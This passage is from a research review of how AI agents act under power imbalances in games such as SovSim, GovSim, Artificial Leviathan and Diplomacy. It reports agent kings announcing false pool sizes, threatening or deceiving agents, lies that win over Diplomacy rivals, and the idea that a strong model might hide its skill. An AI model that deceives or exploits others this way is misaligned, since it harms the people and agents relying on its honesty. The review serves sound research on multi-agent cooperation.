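| **Gemma-3-27B** | 8% | 0% | 100% | 1.0 |
| **Mistral-Large-3** | 12% | 60% | 100% | 1.0 |

The 8% figure common among equals corresponds to one month in twelve. Several models took $15 each for eleven months and then emptied the pool in the twelfth, when there were no later months to preserve it for.

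When one agent is a king, who causes the pool to collapse varies by model. GPT-4o-mini's and Gemma's peasants never took more than their share, and their kings destroyed the pool in the first month. o4-mini's peasants exceeded the sustainable total before their king had moved. Llama's peasants and king both contributed to the collapse. In one run, the peasants took $15 each and the king took $60. The remaining $15 grew to $30, but the pool collapsed when the peasants then took $9 each, more than twice their new share.

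Gemini's groups lasted all year because the king limited what it took. The peasants took more than $15 each every month, so they must have taken about $18 each and the king about $6. The king probably earned the least for most of the game, despite having the most power.

The same model always plays both the king and the peasants, which makes it hard to tell whether a model is dangerous specifically as king or handles shared resources badly in any role. An experimenter could pair GPT-4o peasants with a GPT-4o-mini king, and the reverse, to see which role matters more.

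Borah also had two people label 360 pieces of the agents' written reasoning as prosocial or individualistic. Borah reports that subordinates reasoned more prosocially than leaders, which is true for most models but not all. With o3, subordinates were prosocial in 68% of cases under a boss and 62% under a king, compared with 83% for bosses and 78% for kings. GPT-4o's king was also slightly more prosocial than its peasants. Each percentage supposedly comes from ten pieces of reasoning, which couldn't produce a figure such as 68%, so the exact values are doubtful.

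### How models compare with people

Borah also compares the models with the human players and finds GPT-4o's king the closest to a human king. This comparison rests on a misreading. It treats $18.16 as everything the average human king took and $13.41 as everything the three peasants left, although a king can't take more than is there. Cox and colleagues' definitions show that $13.41 is what each peasant left of the $30 it could take, and $18.16 is how far the king went beyond $30. These are the corrected averages for the first month with a king:

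| Group | Each peasant takes | Left for the king | King takes | King's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **People** | $16.60 | $70 | $48 | 69% |
| **GPT-4o** | $12.00 | $84 | $17 | 21% |
| **o3** | $19.80 | $61 | $13 | 21% |
| **GPT-5** | $15.60 | $73 | $26 | 35% |
| **o4-mini** | $27.00 | $39 | $29 | 74% |
| **Llama-3.3-70B** | $15.00 | $75 | $60 | 80% |
| **GPT-4o-mini** | $14.80 | $76 | $73 | 96% |

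Four of the six models' kings took less than human kings did, and GPT-4o's took little more than a third as much as the average human king. This doesn't mean the models are kinder, because the people played only once and their kings had no later months to save for.

### Taking more before the king acts

The first month gives the clearest evidence of anticipation, because the peasants haven't yet seen the king act. In later months, a peasant that takes more than its share may be reacting to what the king has already taken, or may have failed to cut back as the pool shrank.

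Peasants from five models often or always took more than $15 in the first month. Those from o4-mini, Grok and Gemini always did, as did 60% of Mistral's, and o3's took an average of $19.80. When all agents had equal power, these models had rarely taken too much before the last month, with the partial exception of o4-mini, which did badly even then. So having a king seems to have made them take more.

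Some peasants explained this by what they expected the king to do. One o3 peasant wrote that whatever the peasants left would "almost certainly be taken by the king", so it should take the full $30. An o4-mini peasant used backward induction to predict that everyone would take the maximum every month. A GPT-5 peasant called $30 the safest choice because it guaranteed the highest payoff if the king emptied the pool. This reasoning, like GPT-5's maximin reasoning in Chupilkin's game, ignores how likely the worst outcome is.

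The o3 peasant came closest to judging threat as Singer's formula defines it, because it considered both what the king could do and what the king would probably do. Another o3 peasant faced the same rules and took $9. It calculated that if the king took everything, the peasant would end up at most $7 worse off than if it had taken $30, and it accepted this as a reasonable risk.

Expecting a powerful agent to take a lot can also make a subordinate take less. GPT-4o's peasants took only $12 each in the first month, and one wrote that the king would probably take a significant amount. An o3 worker that expected its boss to take $30 calculated that the workers could save the pool by keeping their own total to $30, and it took $9.

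Taking less to make room for a dominant agent only works if there is a limit on how much that agent can take. GPT-5's workers took about $9 each while their boss took about $30, and the pool lasted all year. The boss earned about $26 a month and each worker about $19, slightly less than the $20 they could have earned as equals. When GPT-5 played a peasant under a king with no limit, it took an average of $15.60 in the first month. Neither the workers nor the peasants had seen the dominant agent act yet, so the difference probably came from what the rules allowed the dominant agent to do. By the second month under a king, GPT-5's peasants were often taking more than their share.

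Some of the extra taking could also be a mistake. A peasant might forget the king and divide the sustainable $60 among the three peasants, which gives $20 each. One o3 peasant referred to its "one-third share of the sustainable total". Gemini's peasants, who probably took $18 each, could have made the same mistake without fearing the king.

### A king who misreports the pool

In the fourth condition, the king tells the peasants how much is in the pool before they choose. The king's prompt says that it may announce any amount, and the peasants' prompt warns that the announcement may be false. Across the six models for which Borah counted wrong announcements, the king's announcement was wrong in 108 of 115 months. The kings readily used the option to announce a false amount, but this isn't good evidence of spontaneous deception because the prompt pointed out that option.

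Kings from five of the six models usually reported a smaller pool than there was, which encouraged peasants to take less and left more for the king. The tactic seems to have worked, since across all eleven models the king's average share of what remained rose from 57% to 70% when it could misreport the pool. Grok's and Gemini's peasants always took more than their share under an honest king, but never did when the king could misreport.

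If these peasants had been acting out of fear of the king, a warning that he might also lie should have made them take at least as much as before. Perhaps they believed the false figure and calculated a smaller share from it, though in the first month they had reason to doubt it, because their prompt also said the pool was valued at $120.

Misreporting mainly changed who got the money. For the same six models, it shortened survival by only 0.7 months on average, which could easily be chance (*p* = 0.34), but it made earnings significantly less equal. Gemini, which was not one of the six, was an exception. Its pools always lasted under an honest king but collapsed after three months with misreporting.

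In a separate test, o4-mini identified every false announcement, while GPT-4o-mini was right only 6% of the time. Both models' pools still collapsed after an average of 1.2 months. Detecting the lie didn't help o4-mini, whose peasants had also taken far too much under an honest king.

### Perceived threat in SovSim

SovSim provides good evidence about how agents act when another agent has more power. It provides little evidence about whether they notice the difference in power, because every peasant reads in its prompt that the king moves last and can take everything. It also doesn't measure whether they find the difference threatening. Borah never asked subordinates, before they chose, how much they expected the dominant agent to take.

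We can't tell from the peasants' choices whether they were greedy or frightened, because both kinds of peasant take more. The labels for their reasoning have the same weakness. A peasant that took $30 to get rich and one that took $30 because it expected to lose everything would probably both be labeled individualistic.

To check whether the words "king" and "peasant" influenced the agents, Borah replaced the words with neutral names in runs with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. The results hardly changed. But peasants from these two models almost never took more than their share, so the check can't show whether the word "king" alarmed the peasants that did take more.

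A change to the game would separate the effect of the king's power from the effect of what the peasants expect the king to do. The king could keep its right to take everything, but the experimenter would tell the peasants that the king is a fixed program that always takes $15. If o3's peasants then went back to taking $15 in the first month, their expectations about the king must have caused the extra taking. If they still took more than $15, the cause would have to be something else, such as a miscounted share or a dislike of the king's privilege. The experimenter could also ask copies of the peasants what they expect, as Abdurahman and colleagues did in their town.

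### An agent that makes threats

In *The Subtle Art of Defection*, Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that can make open threats but has no special power, unlike a king in SovSim, who has power but never threatens anyone. They ran GovSim with four agents, one of which followed a plan for behaving uncooperatively. A program wrote several plans, each with messages and an amount to take every month, and picked the one that scored best on criteria such as payoff and persuasiveness. It then revised the plan as the other agents responded.

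The researchers tested six kinds of behaviour. A threatening agent tries to pressure the others into giving up resources or accepting worse terms. A panic-buying agent takes more early on because it fears the others will, much like the frightened peasants in SovSim. The other four were greed, deception, punishing others and moving first to get the best share.

When all four agents were cooperative copies of GPT-4.1-mini, the resource lasted the full 12 months. With one uncooperative agent, it lasted 5.2 months on average across the six behaviours and never reached 12. Greedy agents and those that moved first caused the fastest collapse in the fishing version. Threats and panic buying did less damage, and deception and punishment did the least.

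It is hard to tell how much of the damage came from the other agents' reactions. With GPT-4.1-mini, 34.4% of all catches were above the sustainable limit. The uncooperative agent made only a quarter of the catches, so the others must have overfished too. They may have been reacting to its behaviour, or they may have just kept catching the same amount, which becomes overfishing as the stock shrinks. The 34.4% is an average over all six behaviours, so it doesn't show how agents responded to threats specifically.

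Researchers could combine the two studies by having a SovSim boss and king each make the same threat in some runs and none in others. They could then see whether subordinates take a threat more seriously when the agent making it can carry it out.

### When the richer agent has too little to gain

Inequality can also end cooperation because the richer agent no longer benefits from it. *Social dilemmas among unequals* (Hauser, Hilbe et al., 2019) studied repeated games in which players contribute to a shared pot. The players could differ in how much they had available to contribute and in how productive their contributions were.

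Suppose two players share a pot that multiplies every contribution by 1.6 and is then split equally. If the richer player has 30 units, the poorer one has 10 and both contribute everything, each gets 32. The richer player gains 2 units and the poorer one gains 22. If the richer player starts with 45 units instead, each gets 44, so the richer player loses 1 unit by cooperating. A threat by the poorer player to stop contributing wouldn't deter the richer one, who would be better off without the arrangement. In this example, cooperation can't last if the richer player has more than four times as much as the poorer one.

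The limit changes if one player's contributions are more productive than the other's. If the richer player's contributions grow by a factor of 1.9 and the poorer one's by 1.3, cooperation can survive a gap of up to 13 to 1. Swapping the factors lowers the limit to about 2.7 to 1. Hauser and colleagues likewise concluded that extreme inequality prevents cooperation, but that some inequality can help when players differ in productivity. In their experiment with people, groups did best when the more productive players also had more to contribute, and cooperation quickly broke down when the less productive players had more.

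Neither player can take anything from the other in this game, so the poorer player has little reason to fear a richer partner and usually a lot to gain from keeping that partner. The order in which agents stop contributing could help identify why cooperation broke down. If the richer agent stops first, it probably had too little to gain. If the poorer agent stops first although it was benefiting, fear or envy is a more plausible explanation.

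## Forming coalitions against the strongest agent, or with it

Adding a third agent gives the other two another rival, as in Chupilkin's attack-or-wait game, but also a possible partner. A weak agent can look for allies against the strongest one, which can also look for allies of its own.

### Four responses to a stronger agent

An agent balances when it builds up its own strength or allies with others to hold the strongest agent back. It bandwagons when it sides with the strongest agent, usually to share in what that agent wins. It passes the buck when it leaves others to oppose the strongest agent. It submits when it gives up resources or decisions because it expects worse if it refuses.

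| Response | Conditions that favour it |
|---|---|
| **Balancing** | An alliance could win, partners are available, and the strongest agent seems hostile |
| **Bandwagoning** | The strongest agent will probably win anyway and shares its gains |
| **Buck-passing** | Another agent is able to resist and has more to lose |
| **Submission** | No ally or escape is available, and giving in costs less than fighting |

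Some of these responses are better evidence of perceived threat than others. A bandwagoning agent may join the strongest agent only for a share of the winnings. An agent that passes the buck may perceive a serious threat, but because it does nothing, an observer can't distinguish it from an agent that never noticed the danger.

Suppose the strongest agent will take 6 units from each of two weaker agents unless at least one of them pays 4 units to stop it. A weaker agent on its own should pay, but when there are two, each would rather let the other pay. If they can't coordinate and both play the same strategy, each pays a third of the time in equilibrium, and 44% of the time neither does. With five weaker agents, the chance that nobody pays rises to 60%. Each still stands to lose 6 units, so a larger group can be less likely to resist even when its members feel just as threatened.

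Poulshock (2019), in *The Foundations of Political Realism*, found a similar problem in a mathematical model of power. Agents in the model spend power to help or harm each other, and each unit spent either adds 2 units to the recipient's power or removes 3. When several agents rebel against a dominant one, those that stay out do better than if nobody had rebelled, while the rebels generally do worse. In one example, only the second-strongest agent prefers a rebellion by everyone to the existing order.

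In the model, a weak agent that can't resist also has a reason to submit, because it does better by paying tribute than by going unprotected. A much stronger agent then has reason to defend its tributary, because an attacker would be destroying a source of the stronger agent's income. If the two are closer in strength, the stronger one may prefer to let the attacker weaken its tributary, so paying tribute to an agent that is only slightly stronger is a less reliable way to get protection.

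Poulshock chose the model's settings because they seemed to produce the behaviour he wanted, and he assumed that agents want others to be weak. The model shows that a few assumptions are enough to produce these responses, but it isn't evidence that real agents behave this way.

### Who joins whom

In 1956 the sociologist Theodore Caplow analysed coalitions among three parties of unequal strength. William Gamson developed a broader theory in 1961, in which partners expect to divide their winnings in proportion to the strength each contributes. Suppose three agents have strengths of 4, 3 and 2, and any alliance with more than half the total wins the whole prize. Any two of them can then win:

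| Alliance | Strongest gets | Middle gets | Weakest gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Strongest and middle** | 4/7 (57%) | 3/7 (43%) | 0 |
| **Strongest and weakest** | 4/6 (67%) | 0 | 2/6 (33%) |
| **Middle and weakest** | 0 | 3/5 (60%) | 2/5 (40%) |

The strongest agent expects a large share, so the middle and weakest agents each do better with each other than with it. They should therefore join forces and leave it with nothing, even if neither is afraid of it.

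Caplow made a slightly different prediction, that the weakest party might join either the strongest or the middle one. He assumed that each party wants to control the others. The weakest can't control either possible partner, so it has no reason to prefer one to the other.

The strongest agent can also attract a partner by asking for less than a proportional share. If it offers the weakest agent half the prize, both do better than under Gamson's prediction. The middle agent can then make a better offer, and so on. Any division can be upset this way, because some pair always holds two thirds of the prize or less and could take all of it by combining. If agents bargain freely, being the strongest of the three neither helps nor hurts in this game. The prediction that the weak combine against the strong depends on agents expecting proportional shares.

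Fear could still affect the choice if the weakest agent thinks about what its partner might do after they have won. Under the contest function with *m* = 2, it would have a 31% chance of beating the middle agent and a 20% chance of beating the strongest. So it has two reasons to choose the middle agent, a larger share and a less dangerous partner, and we can't tell from its choice alone which one mattered.

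The calculation changes if the strengths are 6, 3 and 2. The two weaker agents have a combined strength of only 5, so they can't beat the strongest, which doesn't need a partner. Submission or bandwagoning then makes more sense than balancing. But this sharp change depends on the larger side always winning. With *m* = 1, an alliance with a strength of 5 beats an opponent of 4 about 56% of the time and an opponent of 6 about 45% of the time, so balancing might still be worth trying.

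Weaker agents can also end up opposing the strongest without forming an alliance. Li and Morse (2018), in *The Power Allocation Game on A Network*, analysed three hostile countries with strengths of 8, 6 and 4, the same proportions as 4, 3 and 2. Each country divides its strength among its rivals and is in danger if they direct more against it than it has. In one equilibrium, every attack meets an equal attack:

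| Attacker | Against the strongest | Against the middle | Against the weakest |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Strongest (8)** | – | 5 | 3 |
| **Middle (6)** | 5 | – | 1 |
| **Weakest (4)** | 3 | 1 | – |

The two weaker countries direct 8 of their 10 units against the strongest, although each acts alone. Li and Morse proved that when all the countries are hostile to each other, such a balance is possible only if no country is stronger than all its rivals combined. Strengths of 6, 3 and 2 don't meet that condition, because 6 is more than 3 plus 2.

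The game has other equilibria in which only one country survives, and the survivor can be the weakest. If the strongest and middle countries each spend 6 units on the other, the weakest needs only 3 units against the strongest and 1 against the middle to eliminate both.

### A three-way duel

A duel between three agents shows how being the strongest can be dangerous in itself. Suppose they hit their targets 90%, 70% and 50% of the time. All three fire at once in each round, and each aims at its strongest remaining opponent. The middle and weakest agents both aim at the strongest, which survives the first round only if both miss, a chance of 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. The middle agent survives if the strongest misses, a chance of 0.10. Nobody aims at the weakest. If the survivors keep firing until at most one is left, these are the results:

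| Agent | Hit rate | Survives the first round | Is the only survivor at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Strongest** | 0.9 | 15% | 6.5% |
| **Middle** | 0.7 | 10% | 3.6% |
| **Weakest** | 0.5 | 100% | 80% |

In the remaining 10% of duels, the last two agents kill each other.

Each of the three agents aims at its stronger opponent because it would rather face the weaker one in the next round. So the two weaker agents both aim at the strongest, without exchanging messages or agreeing on a target. They also don't need to judge anyone's intentions, because the rules make everyone shoot. In Singer's formula, intent is the same for all three, so only capability distinguishes them.

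The best shooter would gain by hiding its skill, because nobody would aim at it in the first round if the others thought it was the worst. Language-model agents are often poor at recognising which model they face, which could protect a very capable model from being targeted for its strength.

The weakest agent loses its advantage if the strongest can be satisfied or if agents don't have to attack. In many simulations, agents can farm or trade instead, so opposing the strongest agent may only draw its attention.

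### What models advise states to do

Researchers have studied coalitions among language-model agents much less than games between two of them. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) describes the subject as missing from the literature and reports 2,400 coalition episodes. A prompting method called Coalition-of-Thought made the coalitions in those episodes more stable.

The most direct evidence on balancing comes from asking models for foreign policy advice. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) gave seven models short written scenarios and asked what a particular state should do. Its 100 scenarios about alliances each offer balancing and one alternative, which is bandwagoning in 36 scenarios, buck-passing in 31 and power maximisation (building up strength aggressively in order to dominate) in 33. None of the scenarios treats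 submission as a separate response.

All seven models chose balancing more than 70% of the time. Mixtral 8x22B chose it 8.63 percentage points more often than Gemini 1.5 Pro, but the models didn't differ significantly in their alliance advice. Bandwagoning or buck-passing came second, depending on the model. Every model chose power maximisation least often, and the highest rate was Qwen2 72B's, at 6.67%.

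Balancing is an option in every scenario, so a model choosing at random would pick it 50% of the time. It would pick power maximisation only 16.5% of the time, because just a third of the scenarios offer it. Qwen's 6.67% therefore means it chose power maximisation in about a fifth of the scenarios where it could. The models do lean towards balancing, but less strongly than a figure above 70% might suggest.

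The wording also makes it hard to tell why the models chose balancing. In one scenario, a regional power is building up its military and challenging the dominant state. A neighbour can either resist the rising power "over fears that they may come to dominate regional politics" or join it in the hope of a more advantageous world order. Each answer combines an action with a reason, and the models had to reply with a single letter. A model that chose balancing may have done so because of the stated fear, or it may have favoured the action regardless of the reason.

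Vignettes have other limits. The model faces no consequences for its advice, and no other agent reacts to it. The scenarios also name real countries, so a model may repeat what it has read about them instead of working out who could win. Gemini, for instance, was less likely than the other models to advise China, the United Kingdom and Russia to balance, and more likely to recommend buck-passing. The models all date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may give different advice.

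Jensen and colleagues could learn more from the same answers by sorting them by the gap in power between the two countries. The scenario about the regional power includes closely matched pairs, such as Britain and France, and unequal ones, such as the United States and Mexico. If models' recommendations depend on the chance of success, they should recommend balancing less often as the gap widens, unless the weaker country has strong allies. If they recommend it just as often to a country with no chance of success, they are probably following a general rule about rising powers.

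### One ruler in Artificial Leviathan

Submission was the main outcome of an early simulation with GPT-3.5, a model now several generations old. *Artificial Leviathan* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether agents would move from a war of all against all to peace under a single ruler, as the philosopher Thomas Hobbes described. Nine agents each started with 2 units of food and 10 units of land, and each ate 1 unit of food a day. Every day, an agent could farm, trade, give something away or rob another agent.

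An agent being robbed could resist or concede. If it resisted, the stronger of the two was more likely to win. Conceding made it the robber's permanent subordinate, and the robber, as its superior, could take anything from it but was supposed to protect it from others. When a superior conceded to another agent, all its subordinates also came under that agent.

In the four baseline runs, all the agents ended up under one ruler. In one of them, this took 21 days. Dai and colleagues also compared behaviour before and after a single ruler emerged, across 85 runs with various settings:

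| Share of all actions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| **Robbery** | 39.1% | 3.7% |
| **Robbery that the victim resisted** | 31.2% | 1.0% |
| **Farming** | 47.7% | 73.7% |
| **Trade offers** | 13.2% | 22.8% |
| **Trade offers that were accepted** | 4.4% | 6.8% |

Robbery fell sharply, but partly because of the rules. Subordinates couldn't act against their superior or resist what it took, so submission automatically prevented many possible fights. The rise in trade is also weaker evidence of trust than it looks, because agents made more offers under a ruler but accepted about 30% of them, compared with 33% before.

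The rules also made a single ruler likely. Concessions were permanent and subordinates changed hands as a group, so the number of independent agents could never rise. With nine agents, eight concessions between independent agents were enough to put everyone under one ruler. Agents also couldn't form alliances as equals, such as by promising to defend each other, so the simulation can't show that weak agents would rather submit than balance against a stronger agent.

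The gap in strength was also surprisingly small. An agent with strength $s_1$ beat one with strength $s_2$ with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_1 - s_2)}}$$

The agents' strengths averaged 0.7 with a standard deviation of 0.2, so the strongest of nine agents would typically be about 0.6 ahead of the weakest. That gave it only a 64% chance of beating the weakest in a fight. A few unlucky fights could easily make an agent seem much weaker than it was, since an agent has a one in eight chance of losing three fights in a row to an equally strong opponent.

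### Fear or deference

The effect of memory suggests that agents conceded because they expected to lose, not just out of deference to a higher rank. Groups with longer memories reached a single ruler sooner, with a correlation of −0.38 across 83 runs. Groups whose agents remembered only one day took more than 90 days on average. Agents could see their own rank in the prompt regardless of memory length, so deference alone wouldn't explain why remembering past fights made a difference.

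But according to the prompt, conceding made sense only after many defeats by the same robber, so agents without a record of those defeats had been told to resist. The memory effect could therefore come from following the prompt as much as from learned fear.

Another result suggests that GPT-3.5 wasn't much inclined to concede. Dai and colleagues varied top-p, a setting that limits a model to its more probable words. At 0.5, the agents only robbed and resisted. Concessions therefore seem to have depended on the model sometimes choosing a less likely answer. The rules made every concession permanent, so even occasional ones could eventually produce a ruler.

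Dai and colleagues could better separate deference from expectation of defeat by checking which robbers agents conceded to. The prompt listed everyone's food and land, so agents could see who was rich. Deference would be a good explanation if agents conceded to rich robbers that had never beaten them. If they conceded only to robbers that had beaten them repeatedly, regardless of wealth, they probably expected to lose again.

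The peace that followed also depended on the kind of resource involved. The ruler in Dai and colleagues' simulation could take whatever it wanted, much like Borah's kings, whose groups usually destroyed their common pool. But farming in Dai's simulation never wore out the land, so a greedy ruler could impoverish its subordinates without destroying what everyone lived on.

### Diplomacy

Players can form real coalitions in the board game Diplomacy. Seven European powers compete for 34 supply centres, each of which can support one army or fleet, and a power wins by controlling 18. All players move at the same time. A unit normally can't dislodge another without support, so players spend much of the game negotiating for help and deciding whom to betray.

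Programs were good at Diplomacy before general-purpose language models were. Meta's Cicero reached human level in 2022 by combining a small language model with planning algorithms, and a later analysis attributed its success mainly to strategy rather than persuasion. Richelieu, from 2024, learned partly by playing against itself. These results show how well the agents play, but not whether their rivals joined forces against them.

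Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, built a system that lets language models play the full game of Diplomacy without special training. In their benchmark, each tested model played 20 games as France, while six copies of Devstral-Small, a 24-billion-parameter model, played the other powers. After every round of negotiation, each power rated its relationship with the others from −2 (enemy) to 2 (ally).

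The other powers' ratings of a player typically fell as its military grew. This is consistent with balancing, at least in how the powers judged each other, but they may have rated the player as an enemy because it had attacked them rather than because it had grown strong. A power gains units by capturing supply centres, often from its neighbours. Duffy and colleagues could test this by looking only at powers that the growing player had never attacked. In the benchmark games, all the ratings of France also came from Devstral-Small, so they show only how one small model reacts to a strong neighbour.

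Strength didn't always make a player unpopular. OpenAI's o3 usually built up a large military and still kept good relationships, while Kimi-K2, which scored about as well, was much less liked. Duffy and colleagues suspected that o3's friendships held it back by making it reluctant to take territory from allies. When they removed negotiation, o3's lead over Kimi-K2 grew from 0.65 points to 3.1. But this change could easily be chance, judging by the *p*-values for the two leads (0.79 and 0.021).

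Words alone could also change these ratings. In another experiment, Mistral-Small played every power except Turkey, and all of them began by treating Turkey as an enemy. The model playing Turkey had one round of negotiation to win them over. Lies and sincere apologies worked much better than appeals to reason, empathy or fairness. Turkey's army stayed the same, so the other powers must have changed their view of its intentions or gone along with its messages. A coalition of such agents might therefore break up even if the danger it faces hasn't changed.

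Ratings are also a poor substitute for a count of moves. To show that agents combine against a leader, researchers would need to count how often the others attack it, support attacks on it or stop fighting each other, and compare this with how they treat an equally close power that isn't ahead. Duffy and colleagues' main results don't include such a count.

Win rates provide some indirect evidence, and they don't suggest that the other powers balanced effectively against the strongest one. When Devstral-Small played France with a prompt that strongly urged it to attack, its wins rose from 3 in 10 games to 9 in 10. If the other powers had combined successfully against a growing France, it should have won less often. They may have seen the danger but failed to act, since small models tended to play passively. With the original prompts, Mistral-Small ordered its units to stay where they were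 58.9% of the time.

Duffy and colleagues also report that some models changed their strategies dramatically against stronger models. This could be submission, but a good player also adapts to a stronger opponent without being afraid.

*Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the hypothesis that agents use more "us vs them" language as training proceeds, to build alliances against shared adversaries. Even if this is right, the shared adversary might not be the strongest player, and a player may describe a rival as a common threat just to win support.

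### Fear of the leader or ordinary play to win

In a game with one winner, attacking the leader is often good play. A player far behind loses if the leader wins, even if the leader never touches its territory, so it has a reason to help stop the leader whether or not it expects an attack. We therefore can't tell from its moves whether it was acting on fear of an attack or only trying to keep the leader from winning.

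An experiment could separate the two by varying how agents are scored and what the leader can do. Suppose the tested agent has 12 units, a programmed partner has 10 and a programmed leader has 20. The tested agent can join its partner in an attack that uses up 1 unit from each of them and destroys 12 of the leader's units. If it joins, it ends up with the most units, 11, against 9 for the partner and 8 for the leader. If it refuses, the attack fails and no one loses anything.

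In one version, only the agent with the most units at the end scores, and the leader can't harm anyone. In another, all agents simply keep their units, but the leader can take 4 units from the tested agent unless the attack disables it. In a third, they keep their units and the leader is harmless. If each motive acts alone, it predicts these choices:

| Motive | Prize for the most units, harmless leader | Agents keep their units, dangerous leader | Agents keep their units, harmless leader |
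|---|---|---|---|
| **Winning the prize** | Joins | Refuses | Refuses |
| **Fear of the leader** | Refuses | Joins | Refuses |
| **Strong envy, or a habit of attacking leaders** | Joins | Joins | Joins |

When the leader is dangerous, joining the attack is worthwhile if the agent thinks the chance of a raid is above 25%, because it spends 1 unit to avoid losing 4. As in the raiding game, the experimenter should ask some agents to estimate that chance beforehand. A version with six weaker agents instead of two would also show whether frightened agents start to leave the attack to others.

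Diplomacy combines the first two versions, because the leader can both win the game and seize other players' territory. Attacks on the leader would therefore need to be counted separately according to whether the leader was close to winning and whether it could reach the attacker. A distant leader one supply centre from victory mainly threatens a player's chance of winning, while a strong neighbour early in the game mainly threatens the player's survival.

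## What lets cooperation survive a resource gap

Singer's formula suggests that a strong agent will seem less threatening if it can do less harm or if others think it is less likely to do harm. A third approach, from Fearon's and Powell's work on commitment, is to let the strong agent bind itself to a deal. Researchers have tried versions of all three on AI agents, though mostly on agents of equal strength.

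### Limiting the harm

Reinforcement-learning agents that train together for a shared reward can come to depend on each other so heavily that one failure ruins everyone's results. Li and Dennis (2023), in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to avoid this. They measure another agent's power over agent *i* as the most it could reduce *i*'s expected return by changing a single action:

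$$\text{power} = V_i - \min_a V_i(a)$$

Here $V_i$ is what agent *i* can expect if everyone acts as usual, and $V_i(a)$ is what it can expect if the other agent takes action *a* once and then acts as usual again. If all the other agent's actions are equally bad for *i*, the other agent's power over *i* is zero, because its choice makes no difference to *i*.

Each agent maximises its task reward minus λ times other agents' power over it. In one small game, action X earns 3 points, but the other player can reduce this to 0, while action Y earns 2 points whatever the other player does. X is therefore worth 3 − 3λ and Y is worth 2, so an agent should prefer Y once λ is above one third.

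Li and Dennis proved that this objective is equivalent to playing a game in which another agent turns hostile for one step with probability λ. The penalty therefore works like Singer's formula, with power as the capability and λ as the intent. But the designer fixes λ in advance, so the agent never judges other agents' intentions.

The researchers used two training algorithms. In the first, Sample-Based Power Regularization, a separate network learns which of the partner's actions would hurt the agent most, and with probability λ the program substitutes that action for the partner's normal one. The second, Power Regularization via Intrinsic Motivation, calculates the partner's power over the agent at every step and subtracts λ times that amount from the agent's reward. The first is simpler, but when λ is very small the agent sees too few harmful actions to learn much from them. The second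 requires a simulator that can return to an earlier state and try the harmful action.

Li and Dennis compared the algorithms in a kitchen game based on Overcooked. One cook could reach only onions and the other only tomatoes, and each soup needed three of the same ingredient. The cooks made the most soup (nine) when one used a shared pot nearby and the other used a private pot further away. But the second cook could then spoil the first one's soup with a wrong ingredient. If both used private pots, they made eight soups. With λ at 0.25, the results were:

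| Training | Task reward | Power over first cook | Power over second cook |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Task reward only** | 104.9 | 217 | 204 |
| **Staged attacks** | 94.2 | 118 | 71 |
| **Power penalty** | 94.4 | 86 | 77 |

The power penalty reduced the reward by about 10% and each cook's exposure by about 60%. In another version, a wrong ingredient caused an explosion that deducted 100,000 points, and λ was only 0.0001. The power penalty still worked, but agents trained with staged attacks remained exposed to the explosion on average.

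The two cooks were equally strong and shared a reward, so neither had any reason to harm the other. In a smaller game with unequal roles, one agent divided five coins among several bins, and the agents assigned to a bin could destroy its coins by refusing them. But the training made the divider less dependent on the others, so the dominant agent was protecting itself from its subordinates.

A weak agent could protect itself in the same way without the strong agent's consent if it had a safe alternative like the private pot. The peasants in Borah's simulation have no such alternative, so someone would have to limit the king. When everyone else takes $15 from a full pool in the last month, a king can reduce a peasant's earnings from $20 to $5, while a boss with a $30 cap can only reduce them to $16.25. By Li and Dennis's measure, the cap lowers the dominant agent's power over each subordinate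 from 15 to 3.75. Groups also lasted longer under a boss. A king would have little reason to accept a cap without something in return.

The measure also misses slow harm because it covers only one changed action at a time. An agent that exhausted a pool by taking slightly too much every month would look almost harmless at each step.

Power regularization doesn't seem to have a direct successor for language-model agents. *Selection as Power* (2026) addresses the related problem of how to let agents learn from rewards without concentrating decision-making authority in a few of them.

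### Reputation

An agent's record can help others judge whether it is likely to misuse its strength. Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, built a reputation system for 20 agents running on GPT-4o mini. After each meeting, an agent described its partner in words, gave it a score from −1 to 1, and decided whether to stay connected to it. Agents could also gossip about partners they were pleased or unhappy with. Cooperation at the end of the runs depended mostly on the reputations:

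| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Saving energy | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reputation and gossip** | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| **Reputation only** | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| **Gossip only** | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| **Neither** | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Tewolde and colleagues found a much weaker effect. On their scale from 0 (all defect) to 1 (all cooperate), reputation raised the average payoff from 0.07 to 0.32. The payoff rose only to 0.23 when agents also saw how their partner's earlier partners had behaved.

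Partner choice probably explains much of the difference. Ren and colleagues' agents could drop a bad partner, and the cooperators formed clusters that isolated the defectors. Tewolde and colleagues assigned partners at random, so a defector always had someone new to exploit. They also told every agent to maximise its own points, whereas some of Ren and colleagues' agents began with a preference for the common good.

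Tewolde and colleagues' models cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the last round than with one that had no record. When the models could see partners' records, they mentioned uncertainty about others' intentions or strategies in their reasoning for 58% of decisions, far more than under any other arrangement.

Neither study gave one agent more resources to start with. A reputation system can cover a strong agent without its consent, because other agents can still gossip about it. But a bad reputation only restrains an agent that needs partners. A rich trader with a bad reputation may lose a lot of business, while Borah's king would lose nothing because the peasants can't leave the pool.

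### Cheap and costly signals

A strong agent can also simply announce that it means no harm. Tewolde and colleagues left such messages out of their comparison because defecting still pays more in a one-shot dilemma, whatever the players have said. Even in the stag hunt, talk proves little. An agent that plans to hunt hare gets 3 points if its partner hunts stag and 2 if it doesn't, so it gains by promising to hunt stag too. (Messages did go with fewer wars in Chupilkin's game, but before any agent had read one.)

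Giving up resources is a more convincing signal of peace if only a peaceful agent would find it worthwhile. In the raiding game, a peaceful partner gains 4 units in every round that the agent joins the project. A rich partner that raids in the first round gains 7 units on average, then nothing if the agent stays at home afterwards. Suppose the partner publicly destroys 10 of its units before a ten-round game. A peaceful partner still ends up 30 units ahead if the agent joins every round, while a raider loses 3 on average, so only the peaceful partner should send the signal.

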